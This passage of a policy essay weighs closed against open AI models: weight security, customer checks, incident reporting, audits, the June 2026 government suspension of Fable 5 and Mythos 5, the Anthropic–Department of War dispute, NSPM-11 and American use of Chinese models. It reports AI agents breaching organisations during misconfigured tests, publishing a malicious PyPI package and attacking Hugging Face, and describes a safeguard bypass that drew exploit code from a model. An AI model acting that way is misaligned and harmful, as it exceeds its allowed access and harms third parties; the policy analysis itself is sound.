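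Anthropic said that these measures should stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. This is close to RAND's SL3, except that SL3 covers some of the insiders Anthropic excluded. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also refers to RAND's levels, but as recommendations for how securely a model should be protected once it reaches certain dangerous abilities. These are the companies' own assessments, made when their models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

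At SL3, a closed model is fairly safe from criminal gangs, but a determined state may still steal it. Withholding weights at that level therefore does more to prevent terrorism and crime than to keep a rival government behind. It would do more to keep rivals behind if the law required providers to reach SL4 or SL5 before training the most capable models, and if the security services helped them. California's law only requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. No American rule sets a minimum security level, and none of the accord's four layers specifically mentions theft.

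A provider that serves millions of customers cannot completely isolate the machines that run its model, because it has to connect them to the internet. This gives attackers more opportunities than an isolated military network does. A government could require complete isolation only for models in training or those it considers too dangerous to sell.

### Customers, logs and incident reports

Customer identity checks are meant to keep out criminals and rival states. They would make it harder for resellers to give access to people the provider has banned, and for a competitor to collect answers for distillation under hundreds of false names. No federal rule requires them for access to a model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers, but that proposal concerned rented computing power. The accord does not cover customers.

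Universal checks would be intrusive, since hundreds of millions of people use these services for ordinary tasks. A stricter rule could apply only to functions that matter for security, such as advanced biology or writing exploits, while other users opened accounts as before. But providers would then depend on their classifiers to detect sensitive requests from people they have not checked.

Logs let investigators reconstruct what an account did, and they help prevent attacks as well as pursue attackers. Anthropic began keeping customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and said this had "real costs" for its relations with customers. A hospital or a defence company may not want a copy of its work on someone else's servers for a month. A law on logs would have to specify how long providers keep them and who may read them, and no federal law does so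 for AI models.

Incident reports let the government and other developers learn about a failure before it happens again elsewhere. California requires developers to report several kinds of incident, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but these two count only if someone dies or is injured. A model that breaks into a company and copies its files could therefore fall outside both categories.

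The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced in October, will examine whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed prompt reporting of critical safeguard failures and loss of control over autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Her proposal would cover failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

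### Audits and liability

An outside audit is how a government learns whether a provider carries out its other duties. It also means that a state relying on one supplier does not have to take that supplier's word. The closest rule is the third layer of the accord, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord does not require it to publish the result. With no agreed standard, one auditor might test whether a monitoring system catches a hostile model while another checks that the company has written a policy.

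Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. This is a reason to begin audits early, while people can still follow much of what the models do. It also means a government may learn little about the model itself from an audit of the company's procedures.

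Liability makes a provider pay for harm that its carelessness allowed, which gives it a financial reason to prevent attacks even where the rules are vague. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies under existing law, and the Super Intelligence Force is to consider how far existing liability law reaches. Crowell & Moring report that two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers or operators. Existing law leaves it unclear who pays when a customer deliberately bypasses a provider's safeguards. Liability can only supplement the other duties, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

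### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The last duty on the list is to suspend a model when ordered to. This helps with every goal that depends on speed, above all preventing attacks, because a danger may appear only after release. The United States first forced a provider to suspend a model ten days after the June order, under an export law.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

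On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the letter as an export control directive based on "national security authorities". The directive cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

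Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot, could write the same exploit.

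Anthropic attributed the bypass to how it sets its filters. A classifier cannot perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so the company also blocks many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. This margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believed the Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters only within this margin and had not reached the model's dangerous abilities. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours.

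Over the next two weeks Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, which include earlier government access to the most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

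The directive worked as an emergency measure. The company switched off a model used around the world on the evening it received the letter, three days after the model's release. A letter could not have shut down a model whose weights had been published.

The order worked badly as regulation. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from a freely available model, so it added almost no risk. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew something Anthropic did not. Anthropic reports that evaluators from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department itself, considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The order also deprived vetted defenders, the Glasswing partners, of Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

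Better customer checks would have reduced the damage, since Anthropic could have cut off only foreign users. A clear standard for judging jailbreaks would also have helped, and Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A company should not assess its own work, but a regulator could adopt a scale like this and decide in advance what score justifies a suspension.

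Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June, contains a similar process. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. That is a high standard, and the Fable 5 case, as Anthropic describes it, would not have met it. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues.

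Even before Congress passes such a law, American testing is less voluntary than the June order suggests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that refuses an official request now knows that the Commerce Department can take its model off the market anyway.

### Models that broke out of their tests

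All the duties so far address danger from a customer or a thief, but in 2026 some closed models caused harm during tests, with no customer involved and their weights still on the company's machines. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

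A model with internet access can do damage elsewhere without its weights being copied. Keeping the weights private would not have prevented these incidents, because they involved no copying. Stricter customer checks would not have helped either. A provider needs to isolate its tests properly, monitor its agents and stop them when they leave their assigned environment.

Several of the proposed rules don't address this. The June order and the American AI Security Act cover the period just before release, when a company may already have tested a model internally for months. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would also cover development and internal use. The accord's first layer is aimed at this problem and would cover them too, but the companies have only promised to have minimum standards in place by the end of January.

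Supporters of closed models reply that provider control let companies investigate these incidents and stop the work that caused them. The companies had logs of what their agents did and could switch them off from one place. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, it also introduced closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and stricter isolation from the internet. OpenAI cited the danger of Astra, its next model, as another reason for these measures. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done any of this for a copy run by someone else.

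That reply is correct but incomplete. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but according to its own technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were the likely source. A provider that can monitor its models may still fail to do so. OpenAI also decided for itself how long to pause the tests and when to resume them. A strict regime would set a deadline for telling the authorities and require an outsider to confirm that the repairs work before the tests resume.

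### Objections to strict rules

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. His concern about obsolescence is valid for detailed technical rules. The best models improved so much between April and September 2026 that a law naming today's hacking tests or setting a fixed score would soon be out of date.

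The duties themselves go out of date more slowly. A law can require a provider to secure its weights, report incidents and submit to tests, and let an agency update the tests. The June order already works this way, since the NSA can change the threshold for a covered model without asking Congress. The Straits Times reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, in which the industry would have a large say over safety reviews. Such a body could change its rules quickly and draw on the companies' expertise. But the companies would be helping to supervise themselves, so the government would need the power to overrule the body.

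David Sacks objects mainly to the delays that regulation would cause. In August he wrote that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that the United States would handicap itself against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

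Kahn answers that other industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants that all have to follow food and labour law, and the United States won the Cold War with strict controls on nuclear material. He adds that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. These comparisons show that regulation need not destroy an industry, but they don't settle the question of delay, because a restaurant doesn't lose its market to foreign competitors when an inspection is a month late, and labelling rules don't delay a model's release.

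How much a review would shorten an American model's lead on the market depends on how Chinese developers keep up. Under the American AI Security Act, a review could take up to 60 days, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If Chinese companies train independently, the NSA's review will not change when they publish, and a two-month review could take up a quarter to a half of the American model's lead. If they rely on distilling the American model, they cannot start until it is available, so the review would delay them too.

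Even in the first case, the time need not be wasted. The NSA would have the model during the review, and selected defenders could have it too if the rules allowed it, as the June order does for trusted partners. Rival states gain nothing from a model that is not yet on sale. The delay would mostly hurt ordinary customers and the company's revenue. Both matter for spreading AI through the economy, which the signatories of the July letter consider decisive.

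A law can avoid the queue by setting a deadline after which the developer may proceed, as Gottheimer's bill does. It can also exempt most developers. Amodei replied to his critics that many of the regulations Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. With such thresholds, a regulator would see only a handful of models a year, from a few large companies. It would still have to examine each one in weeks, and the Fable 5 dispute, which concerned a single bypass, took 18 days.

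No deadline can answer another of Sacks's arguments. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe "it is too powerful to centralize". A regulator could make a provider safer and more open to inspection, but the provider would still control the model, and everyone who relies on it can lose it in an evening, as the letter of 12 June showed.

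## What does a state risk by depending on a few closed providers?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI models that run on isolated networks, because a submarine on patrol cannot reach a company's data centre and an intelligence agency cannot safely send its secrets to one. They also want to inspect a model before relying on it, adapt it to classified work, and keep it unchanged until they have tested a replacement. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do these things without asking its developer. A state that uses a closed model can do only what the provider agrees to, and it may lose access to the model in a dispute with the provider, as happened in the United States in 2026.

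### The military case for open models

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an early statement of this case written by the Washington think tank CSIS before early 2025, gives particular weight to maintenance. A model inside a military system will need retraining as conditions change. If only the original developer has the weights, the armed forces must go back to that company each time and accept its price. The US Army has faced the same problem with aircraft. It turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower for a new assault aircraft, in a programme worth nearly $70 billion, and chose the company that offered full access to the technical data for maintenance.

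CSIS also expects open models to bring in more suppliers. Agencies could run these models on their own machines without certifying an outside developer, and could retrain them for tasks too specialised to interest a commercial provider. However, CSIS calls its evidence preliminary. It asked the Pentagon to compare open and closed models in actual use and to assess the effect on costs.

The Pentagon has since agreed to use both open and closed models. In May 2026 it agreed to put products from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The open models are Nvidia's Nemotron and those that Reflection AI, a startup, plans to build. Reflection had not yet released one, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just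 signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. In June the software company Palantir offered agencies a system for running and controlling Nemotron models in their own environments, Edwards (2026) reported in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*. A month later more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to defend access to open models, according to Kelley (2026) in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*.

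The Pentagon evidently wants open models as an option, but the models its users praised were closed. Staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later claimed that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had negotiated with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the replacements favourably.

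### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

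Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but thought today's models were too unreliable to control them. On surveillance, he was concerned that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

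The Department answered that the law and the chain of command decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. On CNBC in November, Michael said that most of the Department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they may not use for that work is a risk to the supply chain (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He was describing wider limits than the two the court found in dispute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Department on the narrower ground that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

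The Department could have ended the contract and bought another model, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Instead, on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

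On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two procurement laws. The Department ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

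Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and won one case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. The government had argued that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude after deployment, but it dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

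The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The D.C. majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

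The D.C. court relied on two pieces of evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The first was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This may be a 2025 incident, described in the California ruling, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. If it is the same incident, it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat. The second was that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would breach its terms. This is harder to dismiss, because a commander cannot plan around a supplier's interpretation of a contract.

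The case is still open. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

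By 10 September the Department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models, and Michael expected it to finish that month. The switch took more than half a year, and CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". Even if Anthropic had accepted every demand, Claude might have fallen behind competing models.

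He responded by bringing in several suppliers, most of them closed. That protects the Department if it loses any one of them, but it may not end disputes over use. OpenAI says in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that its contracts with the Department also exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The contract language may give the Department more freedom than Anthropic's did. If OpenAI's summary is accurate, though, the Department expelled Anthropic over limits much like those it accepted from OpenAI.

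### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. NSPM-11 applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. They must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend. Companies must also be unable to make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

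The word "capability" makes this rule demanding, because a provider that promises never to switch off a model can still do so if the model runs on its machines. Taken literally, the rule would keep critical missions off any vendor-hosted model. But the memorandum also lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", so an agency might decide that a promise is enough. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), does not resolve the question.

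Refusals that a developer trained into a model before delivery are another unclear case. They don't disable a working system, and an agency can test for them before it buys. But they can prevent a particular use at a critical moment, which was the D.C. court's concern about Claude. To avoid this dispute, an agency should specify in the contract which lawful tasks the model must perform, then test whether it does.

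As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year when national security requires it, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they can quickly adopt the best models from several vendors.

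The memorandum does not require open weights; it tells agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies" and leaves the choice to them. An open-weight model easily meets the rule on disabling because its developer cannot reach an agency's copy. A closed model can also meet it if the agency runs the model where the vendor has no access. The rule restrains only companies and adversaries, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from forcing the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

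### Private access without publication

Claude Gov came close to meeting these needs with a closed model. Once the model was running on the Department's systems, Anthropic could not access it or directly see how the Department used it. A monitoring program scored users' requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the program could not block anything. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two remaining restrictions except whatever refusals it had trained into the model.

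The main options differ in what they let an agency do and in who else gets the model:

| Arrangement | Can the vendor switch it off? | Can the agency retrain it? | Can an adversary download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the vendor | Yes | Only as the vendor allows | No |
| Closed model on systems the vendor cannot reach | No | Only if the contract allows | No, unless someone steals it |
| Private licence to hold and alter the weights | No | Yes | No, unless someone steals it |
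| Open weights | No | Yes | Yes |

A private licence gives the state nearly everything it wants from an open-weight model while keeping the model from its adversaries. Military needs are therefore an argument for private access, and justify publishing the weights only if other defenders need them too, or if outside scrutiny improves the model more than its release helps attackers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes the second claim, saying that open source enhances safety and security.

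Getting a developer to agree is difficult. CSIS thought closed developers were unlikely to let other vendors modify their weights, and its maintenance argument depends on that assumption. A rich government can pay more for the right or refuse to buy without it, as the Army did with its aircraft. The US government can also threaten a company with the Defense Production Act, though Anthropic did not give in when Hegseth did so.

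If the developer refuses to sell the next version, an agency with a licensed copy keeps a working model, but it gradually falls behind newer ones. The same happens when the developer of an open-weight model stops releasing new versions. The agency would also have to guard its licensed copy as securely as the developer guards the original.

When a state holds its own copy of a model, the vendor can no longer control how the state uses it, and citizens lose that protection. NSPM-11 forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance, but Amodei was mainly worried about surveillance that is still legal. Once an agency can run and retrain a model without its developer, whether through open weights or a private licence, only legislation, courts and internal oversight limit what the agency does with it.

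### Small agencies, infrastructure operators and allies

The Department of War could replace Claude because other companies wanted such a large customer. A town's water company has too little bargaining power to demand a private copy of a leading model, and it may not have the secure computers to run one.

Providers can help some of these organisations through trusted access. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (1 December 2026) reported that Anthropic had made Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for cyber defence, available on Amazon's cloud for American government work. Public-sector security teams can use it if they pass Anthropic's vetting and meet further conditions. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one of its analysts reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a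 job that used to take a larger team months. These are the participants' own figures, and Anthropic did not disclose how many of the flaws were serious or how many had been fixed.

This programme gives a small public agency a strong tool without publishing it. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, and the agency must trust that neither the company nor the government will withdraw access. Private infrastructure operators need a separate arrangement. For organisations that no provider admits, an open-weight model may be the only one they can control, if they can afford to run it or find a local company to do so.

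Even an approved government service can be much less useful than the commercial product. More than 1.3 million people in the Department had used its GenAI.mil platform within five months of its launch. Yet one official told DefenseScoop that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the model to email. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a government also needs software and permissions that let its staff use the model it has bought.

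Allied governments also risk having a foreign government overrule their supplier. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allies. An American company has to obey Washington even if it has given an ally a firm contractual promise. A model trained domestically, or a copy of published weights, would keep working after such an order.

South Korea is an example of this approach. Reflection AI, an American company, has taken part in a government-supported initiative to develop models for the South Korean market. The country would still rely on foreign expertise, but it could keep any weights the company published. At the same time, OpenAI lists Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among its partners in cyber defence. Allies can therefore use the best closed models for as long as Washington permits and keep a weaker model they control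 in reserve.

A private licence would protect an ally less reliably than it would protect an American agency, because the developer might need an export licence to send the weights abroad. Washington could reduce that risk with a treaty or a standing export licence for close allies. Without either, allies have a stronger security reason than the United States to want American developers to publish weights. If those weights aren't published, some allies might choose Chinese models and depend on Chinese developers instead.

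### Concentration

If many hospitals, banks and ministries use the same provider, one failure can affect them all at once. Commey lists three such risks of closed access: intruders may compromise the provider, a government may capture it for political ends, or its service may fail for many users together. But his baseline sets the one-time loss from these events at zero, while it counts a loss for open weights because nobody can recall them. This favors closed access, although Commey varies the one-time loss in his wider tests.

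Using several closed providers reduces the risk, but they may depend on the same infrastructure. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments for many of the Pentagon's new models, so one cloud failure could disable models from several developers. Open weights help an agency that runs them on its own machines. They help much less if the agency rents machines from the same cloud company, and they would not relieve a shortage of Nvidia's chips.

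Open-weight models can have shared failures too. If thousands of organisations build on one popular model, they all inherit its faults, and an attacker can study a private copy for as long as necessary without anyone noticing.

When there are few providers, they can also charge more. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can enter the market, and switching is costly for a customer that has built its work around one model. CSIS argues that open alternatives would strengthen the government's negotiating position even when it buys a closed model. This seems right, and the alternative only has to be good enough that the government could credibly threaten to use it instead.

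Concentration also affects regulation, because the few companies that understand the technology best advise on the rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Even a sensible rule may protect large companies, because they can afford audits and testing teams more easily than new competitors can. OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, annual independent audits and effective shutdown controls. Its head of national security strategy, Caroline Zier, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. This doesn't show that OpenAI's proposals are bad, and experts who move between government and industry may improve both. But the risk of capture means that a regulator needs its own expertise, and it strengthens the case for exempting small developers.

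Capture can also favour open weights. The Straits Times describes the exemption of open-weight models from the government's voluntary tests as a win for supporters such as Nvidia. Nvidia's board brought Huang back as chief executive in November, and both Trump and his vice-president, J.D. Vance, took a personal hand in that decision. People familiar with the matter said the two men did so partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, an investment firm that backs Reflection AI. These reports contain no evidence that this connection won Reflection its Pentagon agreement, but a government that supports open weights also has conflicts of interest to disclose.

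### Who gains from each policy

Open weights widen demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a few leading developers, some of which could become strong enough to negotiate lower prices or design their own chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Google also publishes the Gemma models. Many supporters of the July open letter want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Startups want cheap models they can build products on without depending on a competitor.

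Restrictions on open weights would remove cheaper rivals to Anthropic and OpenAI, which already face price pressure from Chinese models. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, when it listed at a value of almost $2 trillion. But it has not always acted in its commercial interest. When it refused the Department's terms, it lost a contract worth up to $200 million and risked much more business with military contractors.

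The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter against premature restrictions. This second-hand account does not describe what either company asked for. Amodei said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but the company could still have lobbied for narrower measures, such as the chip controls and the action against distillation that he openly supports. OpenAI's signature is also compatible with the report, since a company can support American open-weight models while seeking limits on Chinese ones.

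## Would limits on American open models strengthen China's position?

Washington can limit what American developers publish or which Chinese models Americans use. People who argue about "restricting open weights" often treat these as one policy, although they serve different security goals and can work against each other.

Limits on publishing American models are aimed at attackers and rival states. They keep a dangerous model from people who would otherwise download it, as long as those people have no substitute. They do not reduce American dependence on Chinese models, and may increase it by removing American alternatives. Limits on using Chinese models address that dependence and protect American agencies, banks and hospitals from faults in those models. They barely affect attackers, who ignore procurement rules, and they do not restrict what the Chinese armed forces can use.

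Neither measure would have prevented the break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool, apparently ARTEX, powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek does not need the US government's permission to publish weights, and an American rule on business use would not bind a criminal in Asia.

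### How much Americans use Chinese models

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many developers' models through one account. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reports that by August 2026 Chinese models handled close to 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, nearly three times their share in January. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of US customers' requests in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, and most of those models were Chinese.

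OpenRouter's records leave out anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately, so the House committee warns that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But the records can also overstate it. They leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a marketplace are more likely than others to shop for a low price. Token counts also measure volume rather than value. Rogin and Frankel list large batches of routine work and agents that run in loops among the main uses of Chinese open models, and both use many tokens for little money. The 60% share is good evidence that Chinese models lead in a price-sensitive part of the market, but it does not mean that they do most of America's AI work.

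Download counts reflect some of the private use. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025 came from Chinese laboratories. Other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family on the site. It is hard to estimate use from these numbers, because one download may serve a million customers or none, and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

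### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies choose these models. Their report, published on 20 November 2026, draws on classified briefings, talks with AI developers, and documents, written answers and briefings from three companies.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

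All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said that closed models gave it "limited flexibility", while it could adapt open-weight models as it liked. Price was a large part of the appeal. Uren, citing the report, notes that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token through an API. The committees did not calculate the cost to a company of running a model itself.

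A model that is cheaper per token may not be cheaper per finished task, because it may need more words or more attempts. In September 2025, CAISI found that OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar results. The British hacking tests of July 2026 found the opposite for newer models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost less than the American models on tasks that both could solve. Chinese models are probably cheaper for much routine work today, but in many cases by less than a factor of 30.

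The three companies depend on Chinese models to very different degrees. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that American providers host the few Chinese ones it uses. Such a company can replace the model behind a support chat fairly easily. Switching would be harder for Anysphere, because it added its own training to Kimi's weights and would have to repeat that work on another base. These cases show how companies come to rely on Chinese models, but they are too few for a government to judge how many others do so or how deeply.

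### Faults that testers have measured

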